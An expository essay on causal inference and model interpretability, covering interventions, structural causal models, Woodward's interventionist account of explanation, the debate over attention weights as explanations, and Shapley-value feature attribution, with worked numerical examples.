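# Interventions, causal models and the interpretation of learned systems

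## Association, intervention and supervised learning

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a function to example pairs, each an input and its outcome, so that the function can predict the outcome for new inputs. The fitted function is called a supervised model. Lenders use such models to estimate which borrowers will repay, hospitals to estimate which patients are in danger, and physicists to tell one particle from another. The inputs need only be associated with the outcome and do not have to cause it. An association is a statistical dependence between variables in data collected by observing them without manipulating them.

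Causal questions are about what would happen to one variable if something outside the system changed another. Such a change is called an intervention. On one influential account of causation, X causes Y if, roughly, changing X in the right way would be a means of changing Y. Supervised models are fitted to associations, but people still use them to try to answer causal questions. They want to know what made a model give a certain output, and whether the patterns in it point to causes in the world that the data came from. How far such a model can support either kind of answer depends on the difference between observing that a variable has a value and setting it to that value.

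### How a model is fitted, and what it estimates

*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review for particle physicists, starts with a detector whose sensors record deposits of energy. The task is to tell whether an electron or a proton left them. A simulator supplies examples, each with a list x of sensor readings and a label y, which is 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. The model is a function f with many adjustable parameters, and f(x) is its prediction. A loss function scores each prediction against the label. With the squared loss, (y − f(x))², an output of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09 for a proton and 0.49 for an electron.

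Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over the examples small. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the average loss, then moves all the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers it.

A low average loss on the training examples is a means to low error on new cases, but does not guarantee it, since a flexible enough function could memorise the examples. In the theory, "new cases" means only further draws from the same probability distribution p(x, y) that produced the training examples. The expected loss over that distribution is the risk. Because the distribution is unknown, the average loss over a sample is used to estimate the risk, and a separate set of test examples shows whether the fit carries over.

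It is possible to work out what the ideal model would be. Take all the cases that share one input x. Their outcomes may differ, but the model has to give the same number f(x) for every one of them, and the expected squared loss among them splits into two parts:

E[(y − f(x))² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − f(x))²

The variance term is the scatter of the outcomes themselves, which no choice of f can reduce. The other term is zero when f(x) equals the conditional expectation E[y | x], the average outcome among cases with input x. When the outcome is yes or no, coded 1 and 0, this average is the probability p(y = 1 | x). Duarte and colleagues show that the cross-entropy loss, a common choice for classification, has the same ideal solution. A real model with finite data and limited flexibility only approximates this solution.

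The vertical bar in these expressions means "given that one observes", and the expressions describe cases in the proportions in which they occurred. Suppose the training set holds as many protons as electrons, but the experiment produces very few protons. The model's probabilities for "proton" will then be too high, because they reflect the even split in the training data. Physicists who know both proportions can correct for this with Bayes' theorem. The correction is needed because the model estimates a property of the training distribution, and that property can differ in another distribution.

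An input can also help predict an outcome without causing it. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a program that looks for birds in photographs. Birds sit on branches, so a branch is evidence of a bird even when most of the bird is hidden, and using that evidence improves the program's predictions. The same program would do worse on photographs from a place where birds and branches do not appear together.

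### Confounders and structural causal models

Two variables are often associated without either causing the other because they share a common cause, called a confounder. A confounder can also distort the size of an effect that does exist. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and they are also more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. Comparing those who enrolled with those who didn't therefore mixes the effect of the programme with the effects of education and motivation. A supervised model with enrolment among its inputs could predict quite accurately who will find a job and still be a poor guide for an official deciding whether to enrol everybody.

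Ordinary probability notation has no means of expressing the official's question. A structural causal model does. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which fixes that variable by its direct causes and an error term, the error term standing for everything the model leaves out. With L for a person's background, A for enrolment and Y for employment, the job-training example becomes:

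- L = f_L(ε_L)
- A = f_A(L, ε_A)
- Y = f_Y(L, A, ε_Y)

The equations run only from right to left, so background and chance determine enrolment, but enrolment does not determine background. Their graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here from L to A, from L to Y and from A to Y. Given random values for the error terms, the equations generate a population of people with backgrounds, enrolments and jobs, the kind of data that a survey would collect. An elaborate regression could do this too. Wang and colleagues call the equations structural because they also define what would happen if someone removed or replaced one of them.

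The theory represents an intervention by that replacement. To represent enrolling everyone, we replace the equation for A with A = 1 and leave the equations for L and Y unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow into A and keeps the arrow out of it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the now standard notation for this, the do-operator, in which do(A = 1) means that an intervention has set A to 1. P(Y | do(A = 1)) is the distribution of employment when the intervention enrols everyone, whereas P(Y | A = 1) is the distribution among the people who enrol in the unaltered system. Under the intervention, enrolment no longer depends on background and so carries no information about it. Any difference in employment between do(A = 1) and do(A = 0) must therefore be an effect of enrolment.

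All of this assumes that one equation can change while the others stay the same. This assumption, called autonomy or modularity, does not always hold in real systems. For instance, giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or how they report their symptoms, in which case the equation for the outcome changes too. There are exact criteria for which manipulations count as interventions, and using the do-operator presupposes a manipulation that meets them.

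### The barometer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a simpler case, in which the whole association is spurious. Atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, but the barometer has no influence on the weather. Some invented numbers show how much observing the barometer reading differs from setting it. Suppose pressure is low half the time. The barometer falls with probability 0.9 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. Storms occur with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.2 otherwise, and are independent of the barometer reading given the pressure.

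Suppose first that an observer sees the barometer fall. It falls on half of all occasions:

P(falls) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

On most of those occasions the pressure is low, as Bayes' theorem shows:

P(low | falls) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9

The chance of a storm is therefore an average over the two states of the pressure, with weights 0.9 and 0.1:

P(storm | falls) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

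Now suppose that someone pushes the needle down, having decided to do so by tossing a coin. The equation that made the barometer depend on the pressure has gone, and "the barometer is down" has taken its place. The position of the needle is no longer evidence about the pressure, which is low half the time, as it always was. The storm equation has not changed, so the same two storm probabilities enter the average, but with weights of 0.5 each:

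P(storm | do(falls)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

This is the overall frequency of storms. The chance of a storm is also 0.5 if someone pushes the needle up, but it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 if an observer sees that the barometer has not fallen.

A supervised model trained on a long record of barometer readings and storms, with the barometer as its only input, would learn to predict a storm with probability 0.74 when the barometer is falling and 0.26 otherwise. These are the best forecasts possible from that input. The difference of 0.48 is entirely association, because the barometer has no effect on storms. More data of the same kind would make the two probabilities more precise but would not move their difference towards zero, because training estimates only the association.

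### Three rungs of questions

Pearl sorts questions by how much one must know to answer them, and calls the result a ladder. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a typical question for each rung:

- Associational: what does a symptom tell us about the disease?
- Interventional: if I take aspirin, will my headache go?
- Counterfactual: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

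They place supervised learning on the associational rung. The difference between the interventional and counterfactual rungs is harder to see, and Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a borrowed example. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly. You say heads and lose. As a policy, saying heads has the same expected payoff as saying tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But on this toss, given that you said heads and lost, saying tails would have won you $10,000. A counterfactual question is about a particular case and takes into account what actually happened.

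The three kinds of question can have very different answers in the same system. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a population in which a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant people usually have high blood pressure, and doctors who notice high blood pressure usually prescribe a certain drug. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all non-resistant patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

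In the records of this population, 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. A model fitted to the records would correctly predict better survival for the treated. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only the resistant 25 per cent would survive, whereas 40 per cent would survive if no one received it (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3). On average the drug does harm. It looks beneficial because the doctors were unknowingly giving it mostly to people with resistance, which is the confounder here. An association can therefore have the opposite sign from the effect, rather than only overstating it as in the job-training case.

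The counterfactual question is what share of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. The equations give about 2 per cent. A randomised trial could find the 25 and 40 per cent figures, but no trial could measure the 2 per cent directly, since nobody can revive these patients and treat them. Estimating it requires the equations, or assumptions strong enough to replace them. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, evidence from one rung leaves questions on the higher rungs without a unique answer.

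### Inside a neural network

Many of the supervised models that people try to interpret are neural networks, which compute their output in successive layers of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. With that function, inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.5 give a total of 1.5, which the unit passes on; if the second input were 2, the total would be −0.5 and the unit would pass on 0. The value that a unit or group of units takes for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases, called parameters, which normally stay fixed afterwards, whereas activations vary with the input. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues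 (2026) write the computation as a chain in which a⁽⁰⁾ is the input x, each later a⁽ˡ⁾ is a function of a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, and the last one is the output. An equation thus determines each activation from earlier values, much like a variable in a structural causal model. A researcher can carry out the replacement that do() describes by overwriting the activations at some layer with chosen values and running the remaining layers.

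That kind of access is seldom available for the world that supplied the training data, which is often what people want to learn about. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that training directly optimises supervised models only to make associations, while researchers often use them hoping to infer properties of the natural world or find hypotheses about it. Lipton's example is a simple regression that might reveal a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. Those associations reflect causes, but a regression could show an equally strong association between barometer readings and storms, which barometers do not cause. Lipton therefore hoped only that models might suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment.

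## What counts as a causal explanation on the interventionist account

In the barometer example, someone tossed a coin to decide whether to push the needle down. If they had decided by looking at the sky, the needle's position would still have been associated with storms. The interventionist account of causation, developed most fully by the philosopher James Woodward, starts from the difference between these two ways of moving the needle. It specifies which changes to X count as interventions and defines the causes of Y by what would happen to Y under those interventions. On this account, an explanation is information about how the outcome would have differed if conditions had been different.

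### Why a free action is not enough

An earlier version of the idea relied on human agency. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that one event causes another if and only if a free agent could use the first as an effective means to the second. In their probabilistic terms, A causes B if B is more probable given that an agent has freely chosen to bring about A than it would be otherwise.

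Menzies and Price's theory was meant to define causation without presupposing it. They argued that everyone learns early in life what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, before having any general concept of a cause. Causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, were harder to fit in. Menzies and Price answered that seismologists can move the plates in a simulation that resembles the real situation in the essential respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a small model may look right and still omit processes that matter only at full scale. The model must therefore resemble the earthquake in its causes, so the definition presupposes causation after all.

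A free action can also make a non-cause look like a cause. Suppose a drug does nothing, but receiving any pill from a doctor raises the recovery rate from 40 to 60 per cent because patients expect to get better. An experimenter freely chooses some patients at random and gives them the drug. They recover more often than the rest, who get no pill. The choice had no connection with the patients' health, but handing out the pills affected recovery through the patients' expectations rather than through the drug. Drug trials give the comparison group a dummy pill so that both groups have the same expectations.

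Price later replied that the agency theory is closer to Woodward's account than Woodward believes, but accepted that it lacked some elements Woodward was right to stress.

### Four conditions on an intervention

What the placebo experiment lacked was the right causal route, and an agent's freedom does not supply one. Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, therefore describe interventions by their causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their approach as four conditions. Let I be the process that changes X, where we want to know whether X causes Y:

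- **M1.** I alone fixes the value of X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
- **M2.** I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M3.** Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- **M4.** I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

The placebo experiment violates M2, and setting the needle after checking the pressure violates M3. Since the conditions do not mention people, a natural process can satisfy them, which scientists call a "natural experiment". Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied "soft" interventions, which relax M1. For example, giving people random sums of money on top of their ordinary income adds an independent influence on income without removing the usual ones.

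Pearl's equation replacement has to leave intact any equation by which X affects Y. This works well when the equations are known, but it is awkward as a definition of "X causes Y" because applying it seems to require knowing the mechanism in question. M1 to M4, by contrast, refer to the other causes of X and Y but not to any effect of X on Y. They also define an intervention relative to a particular pair of variables. For example, giving a patient the drug is a poor intervention for testing its effect on recovery, but it could be a good one for testing its effect on the level of the drug in the blood, because the patient's expectations do not alter that level.

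The two approaches also measure effects differently. If Y = aX + U, then do(X = x) yields the whole value ax + U, including the contribution of the other causes, U. Woodward takes the difference between the values of Y under two interventions, a(x − x′), in which U cancels out. In an equation such as Y = XU, U does not cancel out, so the size of the effect has to be stated for particular values of the other causes.

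### Explaining a single prediction

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, uses the textbook derivation of the electric field around a long charged wire as an example. The derivation explains the field because it shows what the field depends on. The formula implies that doubling the charge along the wire doubles the field, doubling the distance from the wire halves it, and replacing copper with iron makes no difference.

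In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward turned this into three conditions. Take an explanation on which Y has the value y because X has the value x, together with a generalisation linking the two. It is a causal explanation if:

1. the generalisation is at least approximately accurate, and X and Y really do have the values x and y;
2. according to the generalisation, Y would equal y under an intervention setting X to x;
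3. some possible intervention would set X to another value x′, and the generalisation correctly gives the different value that Y would then take.

Here is an invented case. A lender uses a neural network that takes in an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and number of missed payments. The lender refuses anyone whose score is below zero. Nobody can read a simple rule off the network's parameters, but an analyst has run it on many altered files and found that, for applicants like this one, the score stays close to

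score = 1.5 + 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − missed payments

The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 20 and two missed payments. The formula gives 1.5 + 3 − 4 − 2 = −1.5, and the lender refuses the loan. The analyst's explanation is that the score was negative because of the missed payments.

Condition 1 requires that the file recorded two missed payments, that the network gave a score of about −1.5, and that the formula is close to what the network computes. The formula need not describe how people repay loans, since the explanation is of the score. For condition 2, we set missed payments to 2 in the formula, leave the other entries alone, and get −1.5 again. For condition 3, we set missed payments to 0 and get 0.5, which is high enough for a loan. The analyst can check this by editing that one entry and running the network, and the explanation passes if the score is near 0.5.

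The edit counts as an intervention under M1 to M4. The analyst alone sets the entry, the rest of the file stays the same, and the edit can affect the score only through that entry. Comparing the applicant with another person who had missed no payments would be a weaker test, because that person's income and debt would probably differ too.

Reducing debt from 20 to 10 also raises the score to 0.5, as does raising income from 30 to 50, so both pass the same test. The applicant's postcode fails condition 3 because the network does not receive it, so changing it could not alter the score. The missed payments are therefore one of several causes of the refusal. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) applies the account to the outputs of trained models. Baron calls a person's causal understanding partial when they have correctly identified at least one cause, and full when they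 have identified all of them and no false ones. Baron also treats the question as contrastive, asking what caused the model to give this output rather than a particular other one.

### Invariance

The analyst's formula holds only approximately, and only for a certain kind of applicant. Woodward calls a generalisation invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions on the variables it mentions, and he argues that it can explain within that range. He and Hitchcock reject the older view that every explanation must cite a law of nature, which would mean the formula could not explain anything.

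Woodward's example is an equation relating a plant's height to the water and fertiliser it receives. The equation may hold for modest changes in either, but it will fail if someone floods the plant or heats it to 1,000°C. A gardener can still use it to explain why one plant grew taller than another, even if nobody can say exactly where it stops holding. Coulomb's law, from which the field around the wire follows, also breaks down at very small distances. Woodward regards the difference between the law and the plant equation as one of degree.

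"All the coins in my pocket are dimes" is a true generalisation, but it fails the test because the relevant intervention, putting another kind of coin in the pocket, does not turn that coin into a dime. The generalisation still holds when the weather changes, but that is irrelevant because the weather is not one of the variables it relates.

Suppose the analyst tried files with zero to four missed payments, and the network's response levels off beyond four. For an applicant with ten missed payments, the formula gives −9.5, while the network might give −4. The formula would not explain that score, but it would still explain the score of the applicant with two missed payments.

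Woodward also uses invariance to compare explanations: the wider the range of interventions over which a relationship holds, the deeper the explanations it can give. This can separate models that fit the data equally well. Suppose the true equations are

Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. A model consisting of Y = 2X + U and Z = 7X + W matches every correlation among X, Y and Z as well as the true one. But it has no arrow from Y to Z, so it implies that an intervention on Y would not change Z, when in fact raising Y by 1 raises Z by 3. Now suppose the mechanism from X to Y changes, so that its coefficient rises from 2 to 4. In the true model no other coefficient changes, but in the other model the 7 becomes 13, even though nothing has altered whatever the 7 was supposed to represent. Woodward proposes that in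 a correct set of equations of this kind, each coefficient stands for a separate mechanism and could in principle be changed without changing the rest. He does not claim that every real system is linear or can be divided so neatly into separate mechanisms.

### Circularity and possible interventions

M1 to M4 all use the notion of a cause, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this and gives up the reduction that Menzies and Price wanted, but he denies that the circularity is vicious. To find out whether a drug works, experimenters need to know how patients came to receive it and whether receiving it could affect recovery in some other way, but they do not need to know already whether the drug works. M2 requires only that any effect of the intervention on Y go through X, which leaves open that there is no effect.

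The account also has substantive consequences that conflict with some rival theories. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, interventionists count the failure as a cause, because watering the plant would have saved it. An omission cannot be a cause on theories that require a continuous physical process carrying energy, or something similar, from cause to effect.

Condition 3 requires a "possible" intervention, but it is unclear how strict this requirement is. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon might well pull on the oceans too, which would violate M2. Woodward replies that the intervention need not be physically possible, as long as we can use a well-grounded theory to work out what would happen if the moon's pull alone were different. We can do this with Newton's theory. He does exclude changes that make no clear sense. Nobody has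 a coherent idea of what turning a raven into a lizard would involve, so "being a raven causes blackness" is at best unclear, and a biologist would do better to make a claim about the genes for pigmentation.

Others find the restriction unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, Alexander Reutlinger argues that we can imagine a miracle setting X to a new value and ask whether Y changes. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* takes a similar view of structural causal models, in which causal relations exist whether or not anyone could intervene on them. But this permissive view tends to imply causation wherever a law connects two quantities. The spins of two entangled particles are connected in this way, yet most physicists deny that one causes the other, and nobody can use one to control the other.

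This dispute matters little for the inputs of a trained model, because anyone with access can change an entry and run the program. It matters more for the things the entries describe. For example, changing the entry for a person's sex in a file is easy, but people disagree about what it would mean to change the person's sex and nothing else.

### Choosing the variables

The choice of which variable to intervene on can also make a causal claim misleading or leave it without a definite meaning. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes a hypothetical trial in which diet keeps total cholesterol high in one group and medium in another. Patients in the medium group are 20 per cent less likely to develop heart disease. But total cholesterol consists mainly of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. A medium total can consist of medium amounts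 of both or of little HDL and a lot of LDL. "Set total cholesterol to medium" therefore describes several interventions with different effects, and the trial result holds only for the mixture that its diets happened to produce.

An explanation can also go wrong by leaving out some of a variable's possible values. Suppose the analyst of the lender's network had used a variable with only two values, "no missed payments" and "two missed payments". The explanation would still meet all three conditions, but it would not show that the network would also have refused an applicant with one missed payment, whose score would be −0.5. Defenders of the account answer that it presupposes that a variable's values exclude one another and together cover all the possibilities. This requirement rules out the two-valued variable but not total cholesterol.

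These limits also leave open how detailed an explanation should be. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, grants that interventionism lets psychological or biological features explain just as well as physical ones. But she argues that early versions of the account seem to give no reason why a psychological or biological explanation would ever be better than a detailed physical one.

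### Wholes and their parts

A more radical worry is that high-level variables cannot be causes at all. In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner derives this from Woodward's own definitions. Suppose that a mental state M supervenes on the brain state P that realises it, meaning that M cannot change without a change in P. Suppose also that M and P are not identical, that neither causes the other, and that P affects a later physical event, such as the movement of an arm.

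Woodward's 2003 definition requires an intervention on M to be statistically independent of every cause of the movement that acts by a route bypassing M. P is such a cause, but anything that changes M also changes P and so cannot be independent of P. This means no intervention on M with respect to the movement is possible, so M does not cause the movement. Baumgartner reaches this conclusion without two assumptions that older arguments relied on: that the brain state was sufficient for the movement, and that events seldom have two sufficient causes.

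The argument also applies to neural networks. A hundred units might each influence the output. Nobody can change their average activation while holding all hundred fixed, so by the same reasoning the average would never cause anything.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind hold the wrong things fixed. We control for a confounder because it could have stayed the same while X changed. A brain state cannot stay the same while the mental state it realises changes, so the demand to hold it fixed makes no sense. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a high-level variable simultaneously changes whatever realises that variable, in some way consistent with its new value. This reply works, but only by exempting the parts of a whole from the requirement that other causes stay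 fixed. An earlier amendment, as Baumgartner reads it, made claims about impossible interventions meaningless instead of false, so it would not have let anyone say that mental states cause movements.

Even with the exemption, a high-level variable may have no definite effect. Suppose two units have activations a and b, and someone sets their average to 2. The activations might be 3 and 1, or 1 and 3. If the next layer computes a + b, the result is 4 either way, and the average behaves like an ordinary cause. If it computes 3a − b, the result is 8 in the first case and 0 in the second, so setting the average has no definite effect, as with total cholesterol.

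A manipulation is "fat-handed" when it changes its target and also changes other causes of the outcome by a route that bypasses the target. Handing out the drug was fat-handed because it also raised patients' expectations. On Woodward's view, changing an average by changing the units that compose it is not fat-handed in the way that spoils an experiment. Changing the average while also disturbing an unrelated unit that feeds the output would be fat-handed in that way. Changes to a network's activations can have measurable side effects.

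### Do attention weights explain outputs?

A dispute about language models illustrates these distinctions. Many networks that process text contain an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each word's internal representation (the list of activations earlier layers computed for it). The weights sum to 1, and the network passes on the weighted average of the representations. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and treated the words with the largest weights as the reason for the output.

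In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) discuss two experiments from 2019 that cast doubt on this practice. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could sometimes scramble a trained network's attention weights without loss of performance, and that they could find very different weights that left its output unchanged. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that they could sometimes set more than 90 per cent of the weights to zero without affecting performance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter responded to such results by showing that some of the tasks were easy enough to do without attention. They also found that the weights could vary much less when the rest of the network had to be trained together with them.

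Grimsley and colleagues go further than the experimenters and argue that attention weights cannot causally explain the output at all, because nobody can intervene on them surgically. They describe a surgical intervention as one that holds every variable except the target constant. The weights depend on a long series of earlier calculations, and Grimsley and colleagues count those earlier layers as part of the relevant system. In their example diagram, a variable D can influence H only through several others. Holding those others fixed would block D's influence, so they conclude that no surgical intervention could explain how D is related to H.

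The diagram shows where the argument goes wrong. M4 explicitly exempts variables on the path from X to Y. Woodward (2007) defines a total cause by an intervention on X alone, which leaves the variables between X and Y free to change. Holding them fixed tests for a direct cause, one that affects Y without going through any other variable in the model. D can fail that test and still cause H, just as a drug that lowers blood pressure can prevent strokes even though it would prevent none if blood pressure were held constant.

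The earlier layers do not prevent an intervention on the weights either. They are causes of the weights, and M1 requires an intervention to override such causes. A researcher can run the network on a text, keep the representations it has computed, overwrite the whole set of weights and let the remaining layers run. The new weights no longer depend on the earlier layers, and because the representations keep their values, any change in the output must come through the weights. This procedure meets M1 to M4 about as cleanly as an intervention can.

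Suppose a text has two words, each represented by a single number, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. If the representations are 1 and 0, the weighted average is 0.9, and an intervention that swaps the weights reduces it to 0.1. If earlier layers have made both representations equal to 1, the average is 1 whatever the weights are, but the heatmap would still show one word as far more important. In that case, the explanation "the output was this because that word had the larger weight" fails Woodward's third condition, because the weights can be swapped without changing the output.

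The experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith are therefore evidence against particular explanations that cite attention weights, but they do not show that attention weights are never causes. A cause only has to make a difference under some intervention, and an output that stays the same under one set of altered weights may change under another.

Part of the objection survives. Because the weights must add up to 1, raising one means lowering at least one other, so an intervention on a single weight is fat-handed unless the researcher drops that constraint. Treating the whole set of weights as one variable avoids the problem but no longer supports a claim about a single word. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about joint training also remains, though it concerns invariance rather than surgery. The earlier layers might never have produced the overwritten weights, so how the network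 responds to them may not explain how it uses the weights it computes itself.

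## Explaining the model and explaining the world

When an analyst edits a loan file or overwrites a network's attention weights, they are studying the effect on the model's output. But people who ask why a model gave some answer often want to know why the thing it predicted happens. The difference matters for Jack, a hypothetical patient in the literature on interpretable machine learning. A highly accurate model trained on biomedical records diagnoses Jack with a rare disease. He has no symptoms and does not fit the usual profile, and the treatment is aggressive and possibly dangerous, so he and his doctor want to know why.

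Suppose the doctor reruns the model on Jack's record with a lower heart rate and every other entry unchanged, and the diagnosis disappears. By Woodward's conditions, the heart-rate entry is a cause of the diagnosis. This does not show that Jack's heart rate has anything to do with his being ill, because the doctor changed only a number in his record.

### Why the model is the easier target

Someone who studies patients has to worry that an unmeasured confounder produced a pattern, that the pattern will not hold for future patients, and that nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. These worries mostly disappear for a model that is fixed, deterministic and freely available to query. The analyst sets the value of an entry in a patient's file, so no confounder can affect both that entry and the model's output. A fixed model does not retrain while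 in use, so it will respond tomorrow as it did today. A deterministic model always returns the same output for the same file, so if the output changes after an edit, the edit caused the change. The analyst can also see counterfactual outputs by rerunning the same patient's file with one change.

The work can still be long, because a model with 50 yes-or-no inputs accepts about 10¹⁵ different files, and the effect of one entry may depend on all the others. Confounding can also return if the explanation uses anything other than the raw inputs. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) object that explanations of image classifiers usually cite pixels, when larger features would be more useful. But they point out that such features may be confounded with the prediction. For example, if one hospital has sicker patients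 and an older scanner, enlarged hearts and grainy images will tend to occur together, and an analyst who compares scans could attribute an effect of the grain to the shape of the heart.

Jack's body is harder to explain. His heart rate might cause the disease, be a symptom of it, or merely accompany some unmeasured process that causes it. In all three cases, the same records could have produced the same model, and the doctor's experiment would give the same result.

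*If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (König, 2023) distinguishes what a patient can do to appear healthy from what the patient can do to become healthy. If heart rate is a symptom, a drug that slows the heart may remove the diagnosis at the patient's next visit without changing the disease. König also distinguishes treating the patient from editing the patient's record, even when only the prediction is of interest. Treating a cause of the disease would also change the symptoms, and therefore several entries in the next record, while an edit changes only one entry. So people may have in mind the effect of an entry on the prediction, of the patient's condition on the prediction, or of the patient's condition on the disease.

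### Shapley values

Confusion between these effects lies behind a long dispute about feature attribution, the practice of scoring how much each input contributed to a model's output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be what a group S of the players could win without the others. The players join one at a time, and each receives credit for the amount by which v changes on their arrival. That amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value of player i is the average over all n! orders of arrival:

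φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. No other rule meets all of the following requirements:

- The scores add up to the total winnings.
- Players who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- A player who never adds anything gets 0.
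- If the players play two games, their scores for the combined game are the sums of their scores for each.

To explain a prediction f(x), one treats the inputs as the players and divides the difference between f(x) and the model's average output among them. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized the method in 2017 with software called SHAP. The value v(S) should be the output when only the inputs in S are available, but most models cannot run with inputs missing. The usual solution is to fill the gaps with values from the data and average the resulting outputs. A conditional average takes those values only from cases that match x on the inputs in S, while a marginal average takes them from all cases.

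Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much depends on this choice. Their model, f(x1, x2) = x1, ignores its second input. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data the two are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, so the remaining 1/2 has to be divided between the two inputs.

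| Available inputs | v with conditional averages | v with marginal averages |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row. Among cases with x2 = 1, x1 is always 1, so the conditional average is 1. The marginal average is 1/2 because it is taken over the values of x1 in all cases. With conditional averages, adding either input first raises v from 1/2 to 1, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each input is first in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/4. When both inputs are 0, each scores −1/4. With marginal averages, adding x2 never changes v, so x2 scores 0 and x1 scores the full 1/2.

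The conditional result does not violate the requirement that a player who adds nothing gets 0. That requirement applies to v, not to f, and the conditional v rises when x2 becomes available because x2 is evidence about x1.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right one for explaining a model. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds to the algorithm. Jack has a heart rate, and his file has an entry for it. Normally the entry is a copy of the real value, and the entries are correlated because the real features affect one another or share causes. An intervention on some entries overrides the copying. It does nothing to Jack or to the remaining entries, which keep the joint distribution they had before. Writing X_S for the entries that the analyst sets and X_R for the rest, we get

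E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The right-hand side is the marginal average. Using it requires knowing only that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real features.

Lundberg and Lee had defined v by the conditional average and used the marginal average as an approximation because it is easier to compute. According to this argument, the marginal average should have been the definition, and researchers who later tried to approximate the conditional average more closely were making SHAP worse.

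Conversely, a model can use inputs that carry no information about the outcome. König describes a model f(x) = x1 + c·x2 − c·x3, for data in which x2 and x3 are nearly equal and unrelated to the outcome. If they were exactly equal, and all three inputs averaged 0, then x2 and x3 would have conditional scores of 0 and marginal scores of c·x2 and −c·x3. With c = 10 and both inputs at 1, the marginal scores are +10 and −10. A scientist looking for predictors of the outcome can ignore these two inputs, but an engineer needs to know about them because the predictions will be badly wrong if x2 and x3 stop being nearly equal.

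### Impossible inputs

Marginal averages also have a drawback, which the two-input example shows. With x1 fixed at 1 and x2 drawn from all cases, half of the queries use the pair (1, 0), which never occurs. This does no harm when the model is f = x1. But training only on the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) cannot distinguish between the functions x1, x2 and x1·x2, since all three fit the data perfectly. For the case (1, 1), the marginal scores of the two inputs are 1/2 and 0 for the function x1, 0 and 1/2 for x2, and 1/4 each for the product. These scores describe each function correctly, but they differ only because the functions differ on inputs that no real case has. The conditional scores are 1/4 for each input under all three functions.

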